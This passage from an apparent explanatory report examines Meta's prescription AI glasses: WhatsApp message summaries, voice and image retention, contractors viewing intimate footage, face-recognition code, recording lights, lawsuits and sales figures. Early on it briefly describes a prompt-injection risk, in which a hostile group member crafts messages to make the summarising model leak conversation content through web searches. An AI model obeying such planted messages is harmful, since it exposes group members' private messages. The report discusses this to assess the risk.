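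Fastly and Cloudflare are meant to act as checks on Meta, but their contracts are with Meta, not with WhatsApp users. Bakos Lang and colleagues wrote that the protection ultimately depends on the damage the two companies' reputations would suffer if anyone caught them helping Meta target users.

Since the audits, Meta has also added a way for some information to leave the sealed machines in readable form. When a user asks the AI about something recent, such as a sports score, the model can write a web search and send it through Meta to a search company. Meta limits each search to 100 characters and each request to five searches, doesn't attach the user's identity, and lets users see the searches or turn them off. Five searches can still carry 500 characters, more than most chat messages. If Jamie suggested a restaurant and the wearer asked whether it was open, a search could reveal the restaurant's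 name. Meta hasn't said whether the AI could search the web when summarizing messages on the glasses.

Adding web search also weakens one of Meta's security arguments. Bakos Lang and colleagues warned that a hostile group member could write messages designed to manipulate the model and expose parts of the conversation. Meta answers in the white paper that features built on Private Processing "do not share any data with anyone else". That isn't strictly true when web search is on, and Meta gives the risk of manipulation as a reason for limiting the number of searches.

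### What encryption leaves exposed

Encryption doesn't stop people nearby from overhearing. In a quiet room, they may hear some of the sound from the glasses' open-ear speakers, and the wearer also has to ask for the summary aloud. The request itself can reveal private information, for example if the wearer asks about a colleague's test results on a bus. Wearers can choose when to ask for a summary, but automatic announcements start when a message arrives. They can turn announcements off under "Communication" in the Meta AI app's device settings, according to Meta's *How to set up message announcement and readout on AI glasses*.

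A saved summary could also outlast the messages it came from. The Meta AI app keeps a history of ordinary requests and answers, and Meta hasn't said whether chat summaries would appear there. If they did, one member's phone could keep a summary for months even if the group had set its messages to disappear after a day. WhatsApp users can already create a lasting record on their phones by turning on reports of what they have sent to Private Processing. These reports are off by default and leave out messages that are no longer available, but they include Private Processing's response. An exported report is a readable file outside the encrypted chat.

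The people who wrote the messages have the least say in whether they are summarized. WhatsApp's *Catch up on conversations with Private Message Summaries* (2025) presents it as a privacy benefit that nobody else in the chat can see when a member makes a summary. This gives that member privacy, but the others don't know that their messages have gone to a server, along with their display names in the version the auditors examined. If one in ten WhatsApp users made summaries, a group of 20 would have an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of including at least one of them.

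Bakos Lang and colleagues suggested that the app disguise senders' identities as an extra precaution. The phone could replace a name such as "Jamie" with a label before sending the messages, then restore the name in the summary. Running the model entirely on the wearer's hardware would remove most of the privacy problem, because the messages would stay on the wearer's own devices.

### The setting that blocks AI features

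A group that objects to AI can turn on Advanced Chat Privacy by tapping the chat's name. WhatsApp's *Introducing Advanced Chat Privacy* (2025) says the setting stops others from exporting the chat, automatically downloading its media or using its messages for AI features. WhatsApp recommends it for groups whose members don't all know each other well but discuss sensitive subjects, such as a health support group.

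The setting is off by default and applies to one chat at a time, so people who object have to turn it on in each chat. WABetaInfo, which tracks changes to the app, reported that members could still forward individual messages with the setting on. They can also take screenshots or paste text into another company's chatbot.

Even when Advanced Chat Privacy is off, Meta's AI doesn't read a WhatsApp chat unless a member involves it, for instance by asking for a summary or mentioning Meta AI in the conversation. *What WhatsApp's “Advanced Chat Privacy” Really Does*, by the digital rights group EFF, corrects a viral post that claimed the AI could read any chat with the setting off.

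WhatsApp might offer the setting simply because some people dislike AI, so the ACLU reads too much into it by taking it as an implicit admission that AI features leak data. Meta hasn't confirmed that the setting will also block summaries on the glasses. WhatsApp's description covers "AI features" without exceptions, so members who have turned it on could reasonably expect it to block them.

### Whether the summaries are accurate

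A private summary can still be wrong, and there is very little evidence on how often WhatsApp's are. The company hasn't published an error rate, and neither audit set out to measure accuracy. When the feature launched, Engadget cautioned that AI is "by no means foolproof". Apple had already suspended its AI summaries of news notifications in January 2025, after some of them turned accurate headlines into false ones.

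Group chats are harder to summarize because people joke, answer questions from an hour ago and change their minds. If Jamie suggests Thai food at three o'clock and agrees to Sam's pizza at five, "Thai" correctly answers what Jamie suggested but would send the wearer to the wrong restaurant. The model may also lack part of the conversation. In the version Bakos Lang and colleagues examined, the Android app included the captions of photos and videos but the iPhone app didn't, and neither sent the pictures. If Jamie had replied with a photo of a menu, the model wouldn't have received that suggestion.

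Small error rates also add up. If a summary makes five statements, each with an independent 97% chance of being right, the chance of at least one mistake is 14%. Someone who listens to three such summaries a day has a 37% chance of hearing at least one mistake that day.

WhatsApp says summaries give users an idea of what is happening "before reading the details". On a phone, the original messages are right below the summary. Someone wearing the Optics frames hears the summary once, with no text in view, and has to take out the phone or have the messages read aloud to check it. Errors would therefore do more harm on the glasses. They could also be more frequent, because a model small enough to run on a phone or in the frames is likely to be less accurate than one on Meta's servers.

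A useful test would run the phone and glasses versions on the same group chats, with the members' permission, and count invented statements, missed decisions and remarks credited to the wrong person. Until someone does this, it makes sense to check the original messages before acting on a summary that gives a time, a place or a sum of money.

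## What happens to recordings and to the people nearby

Someone with a −8 D prescription who takes off the Optics frames can't see sharply beyond about 12 cm. Without a spare pair, they have to keep the camera on their face in changing rooms, at the doctor's and in the bathroom at home. The US survey *2026 Smart Glasses Market Report and Adoption Statistics* (2026) found that about 25% of users wore smart glasses for vision correction.

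Someone who wears the glasses as their main pair has them on at more private moments than someone who wears them only at the beach. How the wearer uses the AI assistant largely determines how much data from those moments reaches Meta.

### Photos, questions and voice recordings

If a wearer says "Hey Meta, take a photo", the picture goes to the phone's gallery and normally stays there. Pictures that the assistant takes to answer a question go to Meta instead. In the US, Meta keeps a recording of the spoken request by default in both cases.

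The table shows how Meta treats each kind of data in the US. The rules for pictures come mainly from a supplemental privacy policy that took effect in October 2025 (Meta, 2025), and the rules for speech from Meta's *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025).

| | Gallery photos and videos | Images sent to Meta AI | Voice recordings and transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | The wearer's phone | Meta, and in some cases other companies | Meta |
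| Time kept | Until the wearer deletes them | No limit given | Up to one year; accidental recordings up to 90 days after Meta detects them |
| Use in AI training | No, unless the wearer shares them | Yes | Yes |
| Who may see or hear them | People the wearer shares them with | Meta's reviewers and contractors | Meta's reviewers and contractors |
| What the wearer can switch off | Cloud processing | Nothing, short of not using the assistant's camera features | Nothing, but they can delete recordings |

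Gallery photos have the best protection. According to Sunglass Hut's *Privacy on Meta AI glasses*, a briefing for shop staff, Meta doesn't use them to develop AI, even if the wearer took them with a voice command. The Decoder, a German technology site, reported the same assurance in 2025 but cautioned that it held "for now". The assurance no longer applies once the wearer shares a photo with Meta AI, a cloud service or another company's product. Turning on "cloud processing" in the settings sends photos and videos to Meta's servers, so keeping the gallery private means leaving it off. Even then, Meta says it collects metadata, such as the time of each photo.

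Wearers have much less say over images they send to the assistant. Meta may use these images to improve its products, including the models behind Meta AI. It asks permission before using "Additional Data", mainly statistics about how people use the glasses, to develop products, but it offers no such choice for images sent to the assistant. The Decoder also found that users can't turn off the assistant's processing of images and speech. In the EU, Meta began using people's conversations with the assistant for training on 27 May 2026, according to Sunglass Hut.

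Voice recordings include background sound, so a colleague's remark can end up in the wearer's account. Meta changes the pitch of voices before its reviewers listen, which makes a speaker harder to recognise but doesn't hide a name or a diagnosis that someone mentions. Once a user deletes a recording in the Meta AI app, Meta stops using it to improve products.

Americans could turn off the storage of recordings until Meta removed the option in spring 2025, according to PetaPixel's *Meta Updates Smart Glasses Policy to Expand AI Data Collection* (2025). Under its Indian voice notice, Meta offers separate switches for storing audio and transcripts, and if the user has turned them off, it deletes both immediately after handling a request. The notice covers simpler voice controls than the full US assistant, but those controls, such as skipping a song, work without stored recordings, which mainly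 help Meta improve its products.

Meta says that Luxottica, which makes the frames, collects no photos or videos from the glasses. Luxottica is part of EssilorLuxottica, which also owns opticians that sell them. Meta and Luxottica do exchange sales, activation and customer-service information.

### Twenty seconds of listening

Engadget's June 2026 review of the Scriber warned that Americans couldn't opt out of storing voice recordings in the cloud, and that contractors in another country might view and label pictures sent to the assistant. Meta's documents support the first warning and allow for the second.

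Bell also found that the microphone stayed active for 20 seconds after a question ended, so the wearer can ask a follow-up without repeating "Hey Meta". Bell linked the longer window to the new Muse Spark model, but Meta had listed the follow-up feature in its March release notes, before that model arrived.

With a 20-second follow-up window, someone who asks 20 separate questions a day would leave the microphone open for nearly seven extra minutes. During Bell's trial, other people sometimes started talking before the window closed, and the assistant responded as if they had spoken to it. The indicator Bell describes is on the inside of the frame, where the wearer can see it but other people probably can't. Wearers can turn off the follow-up setting, which is on by default, but Bell found no way to shorten the window. The 20-second figure comes from one reviewer's experience, and Meta may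 have changed it since.

### The workers who labelled the pictures

In late February 2026, the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported that workers in Nairobi were looking at intimate pictures from Meta's glasses. The workers worked for Sama, an outsourcing company that labelled data for Meta. The newspapers had worked with Naipanoi Lepapa, a freelance journalist in Kenya.

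The journalists interviewed more than 30 Sama employees, some of whom had worked on other projects. TechCabal's *Kenyan workers training Meta’s AI glasses* reports that they also spoke to current and former Meta staff. Labelling, or annotation, gives a model examples to learn from. A worker might draw a box around each object in a picture and record what it is, according to Help Net Security's *Workers reviewing Meta Ray-Ban footage encounter users’ intimate moments*.

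Workers described seeing people undress, use the toilet and have sex. Bank cards also appeared in the footage. One worker quoted in Business Standard (2026) said: "We see everything – from living rooms to naked bodies." These accounts are hard to dismiss because several people gave similar ones, but interviews can't establish what share of the footage was intimate.

UploadVR offered a likely explanation for the accidental recordings. Wearers originally had to say "Hey Meta, look and…" before the assistant would use the camera. Meta later let the assistant determine from an ordinary question whether it needed a picture. If the glasses mishear a conversation as "Hey Meta" followed by such a question, they can now take an unwanted photo. Live AI, which holds a continuous conversation about what the camera sees, can also send video. Prescription wearers are more exposed to accidental recording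 because they keep the glasses on when other people would take them off.

News reports differed on whether wearers had agreed to human review. Fortune (2026) wrote that the footage came from people who had opted in to sharing data for AI training. Under Meta's supplemental policy, however, using Meta AI makes an image available for product improvement without a separate opt-in. According to nss magazine, Meta responded to the investigation by saying its privacy policy disclosed that humans might review recordings. That answers part of the owners' complaint, but their partners and children may never have seen the policy.

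Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months after the investigation, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026), which cited the BBC. Human review continued. Sunglass Hut's briefing tells staff that Meta "sometimes" uses contractors, and the company probably wrote it after the Sama contract ended, because it mentions the EU training that began in May. The briefing also says Meta filters the data to help keep identifying information from reviewers. Meta has not published test results showing how well the filter works.

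### The face-recognition code

The New York Times reported in February that Meta was considering face recognition for its glasses. In April, more than 70 advocacy groups asked the company to drop the idea, warning that stalkers and abusers could use face recognition to identify strangers, according to EPIC's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* (2026). In June, Wired reported that the Meta AI app already contained code for such a feature, called NameTag.

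Android Authority reported that Wired examined the version of the app on owners' phones and found that Meta had added core components of a facial recognition feature as early as January. A security researcher who reviewed the code found that no part of it was running or sending biometric data to Meta, according to Engadget's *Wired found code for an unreleased facial recognition feature*.

The face-recognition design used three models in sequence, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *Meta’s Ray-Ban smart glasses under fire*. The first finds a face in the picture, the second aligns it, and the third converts its features into a faceprint, a set of numbers that software can compare with other faceprints. If two faceprints are close enough, the software treats them as the same person and can notify the wearer.

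How intrusive facial recognition would be depends on which faceprints the glasses could search. Engadget describes a feature that recognises faces the glasses have captured before, which could help someone who forgets names. The Eastleigh Voice, a Kenyan newspaper, reports evidence that the app might store faceprints downloaded from Meta's servers. If those came from people's social media photos, a wearer could learn the name of someone they had never met.

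Meta said it was only exploring face recognition and had made no final decision, and it removed the code from its phone app soon after Wired's report. Sunglass Hut tells its staff that Ray-Ban Meta glasses don't have face recognition, which was consistent with the evidence in June because the feature in the app was inactive. But Meta can update the app and the glasses remotely, so buyers can't be sure it won't add face recognition later.

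### Whether people notice the recording light

When a wearer takes a photo or video, a white light on the front of the frame turns on. Carleton University explains that the camera won't work if something covers the light. During a Live AI session, the light stays on until the session pauses or ends. Some owners have still altered their glasses to film covertly. In the summer of 2026, Meta announced a mandatory update for all its glasses that disables the camera if someone has tampered with the light. Engadget pointed out that the update does little to address wider concerns about bystanders' privacy. Constantin (2026) noted in *Smart glasses privacy reckoning* that Meta was also testing glasses with always-on sensing.

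Little direct evidence exists on how many people notice the light when it works. *Wearable AR in Everyday Contexts* (2025) analysed YouTube videos by people who used such devices. Wearers found the light hard to see by day and easier at night, and many bystanders didn't know what it meant, partly because they expected a blinking red one. One wearer liked the glasses because their fiancée, who disliked phone photos, "doesn't even notice" them. These are wearers' impressions, and people who make videos about gadgets may not be typical owners.

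*Pedestrian Detection with Wearable Cameras for the Blind* (2020) tested how easily people notice a camera in glasses, though it didn't test Meta's recording light. Participants watched a video of a wearer from a passer-by's point of view. Of the 90 who saw camera glasses, 16% agreed that the camera was easy to notice, compared with 87% of the 90 who saw a GoPro. Those who saw the glasses also felt more uncomfortable about being recorded. People watching a video for a study probably pay more attention than people walking past in the street.

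*Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed recent study, comes from China. It surveyed 293 people as potential bystanders and 232 as current or potential wearers. The researchers showed everyone where the recording light was and what it meant, then asked both groups about the same six situations, including a street, a hospital, a party with friends and a gym.

Even with that explanation, only 41% of bystanders and 35% of wearers thought the light was sufficient. Both groups complained that it was too small, hard to see in bright surroundings and meaningless to people who didn't know about it. Most strangers get no such explanation, so the light may work less well in practice than the study suggests.

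On a scale from 1 to 7, privacy concern averaged 5.1 among bystanders and 4.6 among wearers. Bystanders were most concerned about the gym, at 5.5, but wearers rated recording there slightly above the neutral midpoint for reasonableness. Depending on the situation, 52–80% of bystanders expected to avoid the camera and 26–51% expected to ask the wearer to stop. Few would put up with the recording, except in a work meeting, where 35% would, possibly because objecting to a colleague is harder.

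These are predictions about imagined encounters, and people may be less assertive in real ones. The sample was unusually well educated, with more than 80% holding a degree, and fewer than a quarter of the "wearers" had used camera glasses. The study is still useful for showing where the two groups disagree. Bystanders wanted more control over sharing than wearers would give them, and were more likely to expect the wearer to ask first. Wearers with more experience of smart glasses were less worried, but bystanders were concerned regardless of their experience.

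A sound was the most popular addition to the light among bystanders, supported by 72% of them and 59% of wearers. Slightly more wearers favoured telling people in person, but only 35% of bystanders chose that. A sound from the glasses would play every time, without the wearer having to remember to warn people.

Wang and colleagues then interviewed ten pairs, each made up of a researcher or designer and an experienced user, about 12 possible protections. Each had a drawback. For example, a signal that everyone notices interrupts a conversation, and a system that lets bystanders refuse recording makes them do the work. Wang and colleagues suggest adapting protection to the place, with automatic limits in sensitive places. A camera that locked itself in a changing room would suit prescription wearers particularly well, because they could keep seeing without recording. Other people there would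 still need a way to tell that it had locked.

Another option is to record less. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a research review, describes a study in which 150 people judged videos of a device that recorded only when it detected speech. They preferred it to continuous recording on some measures of privacy and social fear, though that doesn't mean they would welcome either.

### Who is responsible for consent

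Meta argues that the glasses give bystanders a visible signal, keep ordinary photos private and leave decisions about filming to the wearer, as phones do. Sunglass Hut tells staff that users are responsible for getting people's consent before taking a picture. It also advises staff to acknowledge customers' worries honestly, then shift the focus to "photo privacy and the bystander LED".

Critics in a 2026 University of Oxford commentary argue that these protections mostly serve the wearer. A bystander can't open the Meta AI app to see or delete a recording, and has to spot a small light to know that there is one. The comparison with a phone also has limits, because people usually have to hold up a phone to film.

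University of Sydney researchers analysed hundreds of social media videos and described men using smart glasses to film women secretly and post the results (*Smart glasses pose new harassment risks, new research suggests*, 2026).

The study shows that the practice occurs in many everyday settings, but a collection of such videos can't show how common it is among owners. YAC News' *Meta glasses used to film women and girls without consent* (2026) reports cases involving police or prosecutors in France, Spain, South Korea, Japan and the US.

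In the 2026 market survey, 85% of American adults supported a law requiring a visible signal, such as a light, during recording. Secret recording worried 78% of women and 65% of men.

### Lawsuits and official inquiries

A federal lawsuit followed soon after the Swedish investigation. On 31 August 2026, plaintiffs expanded an existing class action to cover people who had never owned the glasses, according to The News International's *Meta glasses lawsuit now covers people who never wore them* (2026). The suit challenges Meta's claims that it designed the glasses for privacy and left users in control of their data. Clarkson, a lawyer in the case, told Fortune (2026) that many of those who had come forward were going about their normal lives when someone recorded them.

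Owners and bystanders face different legal problems. Meta can argue that owners accepted a policy that mentions human review, so owners may have to show that its advertising misled them. Bystanders never accepted that policy, but they may struggle to prove that a particular pair of glasses recorded them and that the recording reached Meta.

Other suits followed in September. *Meta faces lawsuit over Ray-Ban glasses and privacy concerns* (The News International, 2026) reports that more than 70 people sued over intimate images that they say workers saw. *New Meta smart glasses class action could test where privacy claims land* (Sellers, 2026) describes a 230-page complaint that combines claims under wiretapping law, which restricts secret recording of conversations, with claims that the product is defective. Some of these reports may describe overlapping groups of plaintiffs, so adding their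 numbers could count some people twice.

In another proposed class action, an owner alleges that the glasses recorded several conversations without anyone saying the wake word, according to Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says*. Meta acknowledges in its voice notice that accidental activations happen and that it stores them for a time. The case may therefore depend on how often they happen and whether a warning in a privacy notice is enough.

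The unreleased face-recognition code has also led to lawsuits. AV Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children* reported on 11 September that two parents and their children in Illinois and California had sued over it. Two days later, The News International's *Meta sued in class-action lawsuit over using Facebook, Instagram photos* (2026) described a proposed class action (possibly the same case) that accuses Meta of taking millions of photos from its social networks without consent to build the technology. None of the lawsuits appears to have led to a judgment by early December, so these remain allegations.

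On 29 October, two Democratic senators opened an inquiry into whether the glasses capture sensitive images without consent and whether Meta trains AI on those images, according to Law360's *Meta Faces Senate Inquiry Over AI Glasses Privacy Risks*. They asked Meta to explain how it was reducing the risks (Dent, 2026, *Senators are looking into 'serious privacy risks' with Meta's AI glasses*).

Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain want a common EU position on smart glasses, citing face recognition and weak protection for bystanders, according to Soares (2026), in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage*. Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the European Commission, agreed that the glasses need safeguards but expressed confidence in existing rules. But a German data protection commissioner warned in September that people could hardly be sure they were using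 Meta's glasses legally, according to *Datenschutzbeauftragter warnt* (2026).

EU member states are backing changes to the bloc's data protection law that could make it easier to train AI on footage from glasses. The changes would explicitly let companies rely on "legitimate interest", a legal ground that doesn't require consent, and would remove an unconditional right to object. That right is more useful to owners of the glasses than to bystanders who don't know they've been recorded.

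### Bans and people who need their glasses

In July 2026, New York became the first US state to ban smart glasses from all its courthouses. The rule covers 1,240 state and local courts, according to *New York is the first US state to ban smart glasses* (Moon, 2026). *Factbox-Countries weigh banning smart glasses over privacy concerns* (Reuters, 2026) lists governments, courts and companies in several countries that were considering restrictions by October.

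Constantin (2026), in *Meta smart glasses*, found that cinemas, American schools and the US immigration agency ICE restricted the glasses for reasons unrelated to Meta's data practices, and that the cinema rule dated from 2014. A promise from Meta not to train on customers' pictures would therefore not lift all these restrictions.

The law firm Stephenson Harwood warns that an employer's blanket ban on the glasses could amount to disability discrimination in some jurisdictions if it makes no allowance for someone who depends on them. That probably wouldn't help most people who bought the Optics frames for ordinary short sight. Under British equality law, for instance, poor eyesight generally doesn't count as a disability if glasses correct it, and an employer could point out that a pair without a camera would correct it too. A blind employee who uses the camera to read documents has a much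 stronger case.

### What the camera offers blind and low-vision wearers

*From Seeing to Acting* (2026), an overview of smart-glasses research, lists reading text, describing scenes and identifying products among the tasks camera glasses can support for people with little or no sight. Meta AI's setting for more detailed descriptions has also worked during Live AI sessions in the US and Canada since February 2026.

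Wearers can also use Be My Eyes to ask sighted volunteers for help over live video. Sunglass Hut says the service has more than 9 million volunteers and 900,000 blind or low-vision members. Aira, another service on the glasses, provides professional visual interpreters.

In *WhatsAI* (2025), a blind co-author describes using Aira on Ray-Ban Meta glasses at an airport. The co-author, who had previously relied on airport assistance, went through security to the gate in under 40 minutes, picked up a coffee on the way, and called the experience "wildly empowering". This is one person's account, and it is better evidence for the usefulness of a hands-free camera with a human helper than for that of Meta's AI.

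A human interpreter can also say when a view is unclear, but Meta AI can give a wrong answer without warning, as it did when it misidentified Bell's pizza toppings. A mistake about a medicine label would matter more. Blind wearers may be less able to check whether a bank card or another person is in view before they send a picture.

Some features that help these wearers also worry bystanders. *WhatsAI* lists the glasses' inconspicuous hardware as one of their attractions, and *From Seeing to Acting* lists recognising people as a useful function. A system that recognised only friends who had agreed to it could tell a blind wearer which of them had just entered the room, without identifying strangers. In Virkkunen's view, benefits for disabled people don't exempt the glasses from EU law.

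A recording light is no use to blind bystanders. The audible alert that most people in Wang and colleagues' survey wanted would at least let them know that a camera was on.

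## What sales figures show about demand

People kept buying Meta's glasses despite complaints about privacy. In the second quarter of 2026, after the Swedish investigation and the first lawsuit, revenue from AI glasses almost doubled from a year earlier, according to EssilorLuxottica's *Q2/H1 2026 Results* (2026). Growth was much slower in the third quarter. Neither quarter's figure separates the Optics frames from the other models, so they can't show whether a frame designed around prescriptions brought in new buyers.

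The commercial argument for such a frame is that billions of people already wear glasses or contact lenses, and most glasses wearers replace their pair every few years. Meta only has to persuade them to choose a different frame next time.

EssilorLuxottica can reach many of these people when they make that choice. At the end of June, it had 19,686 stores, about a fifth of them run by franchisees or licensees, and served 300,000 eye care professionals. But many of those stores don't stock the Optics frames. At launch, EssilorLuxottica said only "select" optical shops would carry them. Almost 2,000 of the stores belong to Top Charoen, a Thai chain that joined the group in April, and Thailand wasn't among the launch countries.

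### Selling through opticians

An electronics shop sells a finished product, but an optician selling the Optics frames may first have to test the customer's eyes, then measure the distance between the pupils, order the lenses and adjust the frame. Some customers come back because the glasses slip, as Hughes did, and most come back when their prescription changes. In the US, the optician may also have to handle the customer's vision insurance.

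All this takes staff time, but it also lets the seller charge for lenses. In EssilorLuxottica's *Q2 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), finance chief Stefano Grassi said the average price of the company's AI glasses was rising and that more buyers were adding prescription, Transitions or polarised lenses. Revenue can therefore grow faster than the number of pairs sold.

The extra lens sales matter because the electronics have been less profitable than ordinary eyewear. Stockopedia (2026) reported in February that smart glasses earned EssilorLuxottica lower margins than its traditional products. Grassi said in July that lens sales and lower production costs had helped improve margins on the glasses, but gave no figure. The group's operating margin rose in the first half of 2026, but partly because of US tariff refunds, so it is a poor guide to what the glasses earn.

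Independent opticians are in an awkward position because EssilorLuxottica supplies their frames and lenses while running shops that compete with them. If they stock the glasses, they may also have to help customers with Bluetooth pairing and flat batteries. OT, the magazine of Britain's Association of Optometrists, reported the launch without giving the association's opinion. Of the two readers who commented on the article, one linked to a piece about the risk smart glasses pose to independent practices, and the other said they wouldn't let visitors wear the glasses in their home. Two comments can't represent the profession, but opticians who are supplied with the glasses won't necessarily recommend them.

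In the second quarter, revenue from EssilorLuxottica's own shops and websites rose 11.9% at constant exchange rates, compared with 4.9% for its wholesale business. Acquisitions such as Top Charoen account for part of the difference, but sales at stores open for at least a year rose 8%.

SGB's *Sunglass Hut, Oakley, Supreme and Ray-Ban Parent Sees Q2 Gains Moderate* (2026) reports that AI glasses gave an extra boost in North America to Sunglass Hut, which mainly sells sunglasses, and helped EssilorLuxottica's optical shops in Japan, Brazil and Mexico. The company attributed growth at LensCrafters, its American optical chain, to higher volumes, prices and good execution, without mentioning AI glasses. If the Optics frames had transformed sales to American prescription wearers, the company would most likely have noticed it at LensCrafters.

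### Where the seven million figure comes from

EssilorLuxottica (2026) reported in its annual results on 11 February that AI glasses sold "more than 7 million units" in 2025, with all regions and brands contributing. The total therefore includes Oakley Meta as well as Ray-Ban models. Press reports that Meta sold more than 7 million pairs that year are based on this statement. Meta doesn't publish its own breakdown of smart-glasses sales, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta's AI Glasses Are No Gimmick*, so its partner's figures serve as a substitute.

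Meta said in March 2026 that sales had more than tripled in a year. Road to VR's *Meta Sold Over 7 Million Smart Glasses Last Year* (2026) compares the 2025 total of more than 7 million with the 2 million Ray-Ban Meta glasses that EssilorLuxottica had reported sold by February 2025. The 2025 total is at least 3.5 times as high. The 2 million covered about 16 months, from October 2023 to February 2025, so sales in 2024 alone were probably lower and the yearly increase larger. Meta's claim is therefore credible.

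EssilorLuxottica sold all 7 million pairs before the Optics frames existed. Those sales are evidence of demand for the earlier models, including among people who had them fitted with prescription lenses.

### Growth in 2026

The table gives EssilorLuxottica's revenue for the whole group, with growth at constant exchange rates, and what it disclosed about AI glasses.

| Period | Group revenue | Growth | AI glasses |
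|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | €28,491 million | 11.2% | More than 7 million units |
| First quarter of 2026 | €7,127 million | 10.8% | No figure |
| Second quarter of 2026 | €7,692 million | 8.7% | Revenue "almost doubling" |
| Third quarter of 2026 | €7,486 million | 7.2% | Revenue up 20%, including hearing glasses |

On 20 October, EssilorLuxottica (2026) reported 20% third-quarter growth in "wearables", a category that combines AI glasses with Nuance Audio, its glasses for people with mild to moderate hearing loss. Wearables revenue was €486 million, up from €402 million a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *EssilorLuxottica Reports 20% Wearables Growth as Privacy Scrutiny Builds* (2026). That is about 6.5% of the group's revenue.

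The slowdown is clearer in how much the glasses added to the group's growth. On the July call, Julien Dormois, an analyst at the bank Jefferies, estimated that they had added 5 percentage points in the first quarter and about 4 in the second. In the third quarter, all wearables together added about 1.2 points.

Much of the fall in growth from almost 100% to 20% reflects a higher year-earlier figure rather than weaker demand. EssilorLuxottica didn't publish second-quarter revenue for wearables, but Grassi said the rest of the business had grown at the upper end of "mid-single-digit". If that means 5.5% and wearables revenue exactly doubled, it rose from about €243 million to €486 million, the same as in the third quarter. Revenue would then have been flat between the two quarters, while the year-earlier figure rose from €243 million to €402 million.

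That estimate is sensitive to the growth rate assumed for the rest of the business. If the rest grew by 5%, wearables revenue would have been about €560 million in the second quarter and would have fallen in the third. If it grew by 6%, second-quarter wearables revenue would have been about €410 million, and it would have risen in the third quarter. Some customers may also have delayed buying in September because they expected new models at Meta's annual event.

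The fourth quarter will be a harder test, because it includes the holidays and follows a strong end to 2025. *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries*, a Reuters report carried by KSL, says EssilorLuxottica's share price had nearly halved in a year before the October results. Analysts blamed concerns about governance and about the glasses, particularly privacy and expected sales. The shares then rose 14% in a day because ordinary eyewear had sold well.

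New restrictions could also reduce demand, especially among people buying their only prescription pair. EconoTimes reports that Norway's government plans to propose a temporary ban on AI glasses in some places, including parks, beaches, schools and health facilities.

### Prescription orders and the Optics frames

Grassi said that around 20% of buyers chose official prescription lenses, according to UploadVR's *Meta Smart Glasses Drive EssilorLuxottica's Growth* (2025). If that held for all of 2025, about 1.4 million of the 7 million pairs sold had them. The number of prescription wearers was probably higher, because some people buy lenses from outside suppliers such as Lensology. This is consistent with the US survey, in which about 25% of users wore smart glasses for vision correction.

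The best sign that the Optics frames may be working as intended is Grassi's statement in July 2026 that the prescription share was rising. But even a large rise wouldn't make prescriptions the main source of growth. If sales doubled from 100 pairs to 200 while the prescription share rose from 20% to 30%, prescription pairs would triple from 20 to 60. People who didn't order official prescription lenses would still have bought 60 of the 100 extra pairs.

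EssilorLuxottica has praised the Optics frames without giving sales figures for them. On 22 April, EssilorLuxottica (2026) said the new models were "off to a strong start". They had been in shops for eight days, and the quarter it was reporting had ended on the day Meta opened pre-orders, so they can have contributed almost nothing to those results. In July, Grassi called their start in North America "excellent". In October, the company didn't report AI glasses separately from hearing glasses.

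### Meta's share of the market

Meta shipped 3.4 million of the 4.2 million AI glasses shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the research firm Omdia that EconoTimes reported. That was 81.3% of a market that had grown 127% in a year.

Omdia's growth rate implies that all companies together shipped about 1.85 million pairs in the first half of 2025. If EssilorLuxottica counts pairs in a similar way, more than 5 million of its 7 million sales came in the second half of that year. Because the second half can be much bigger than the first, doubling Meta's 3.4 million could underestimate sales for 2026.

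Press reports also attribute two lower estimates of Meta's share, 76.1% and 72.2%, to IDC, another research firm. A share depends on the months covered and on whether the total includes products such as virtual-reality headsets, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that Meta gained or lost customers. For example, adding about 270,000 devices from other makers to Omdia's total would cut Meta's share from 81% to 76%, and adding about 510,000 would cut it to 72%.

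### The $299 glasses and other competitors

The strongest competition for the Optics frames may come from Meta itself. Meta Glasses, the $299 own-brand line launched in June, have several of the same fit features. EssilorLuxottica's chief executive, Francesco Milleri, said the line was for younger and more price-sensitive buyers. He also said its best-selling style was an oval one that costs more than the cheapest, so buyers aren't drawn only by a low price.

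The new line makes EssilorLuxottica's revenue a less reliable measure of Meta's sales. Anzolin and Lo Nostro (2026), in *Ray-Ban maker EssilorLuxottica beats estimates as tariff refunds boost profit*, report that another manufacturer makes its frames. EssilorLuxottica makes the lenses and sells the glasses in some of its shops, but it may earn much less from a pair that Meta sells online. If a short-sighted customer bought one of those pairs instead of a Scriber, EssilorLuxottica's revenue could fall even though Meta had gained a prescription wearer. The third quarter was the first full quarter in which this could happen.

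Google is the rival best placed to sell through opticians, as Meta does. It has been developing glasses for its Gemini assistant with the South Korean eyewear brand Gentle Monster and with Warby Parker, an American company that offers eye tests and sells prescription glasses in its own shops. In October, Reuters expected Google to launch its glasses by the end of 2026. Solos already accepts stronger prescriptions than Meta, but going by the Omdia figures, all of Meta's competitors together accounted for only about 800,000 pairs in half a year. EssilorLuxottica also hopes to profit from rivals. Milleri said it was working with the American company Applied Materials on lenses for smart glasses that other manufacturers would have to buy, and hoped to have something to sell in early 2027.

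### Why a sale is not the same as a regular wearer

In July, EssilorLuxottica wrote that "millions of consumers are wearing AI glasses" from its range. Sales in the millions make that plausible, but they don't measure how many people wear the glasses every day, since a pair left in a drawer counts the same as one worn all day. LensCrafters also replaced Snyder's broken glasses, so one wearer may have accounted for two sales.

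Wholesale figures measure use less directly than retail sales do, because a frame can count towards EssilorLuxottica's revenue while it is still on an optician's shelf. Grassi told analysts that timing differences between "sell-in", when a shop buys stock, and "sell-out", when a customer buys it, can distort a single quarter.

Return rates and the number of pairs still in use after six months would show more about demand than sales do, but neither is among the headline figures EssilorLuxottica publishes each quarter. The companies must know some of this, since they exchange activation data and the glasses depend on Meta's app. Use of the AI features would need a separate count, because someone who only listens to podcasts has bought the same product as someone who asks the assistant about every meal. The podcast listener may have little interest in a food log.

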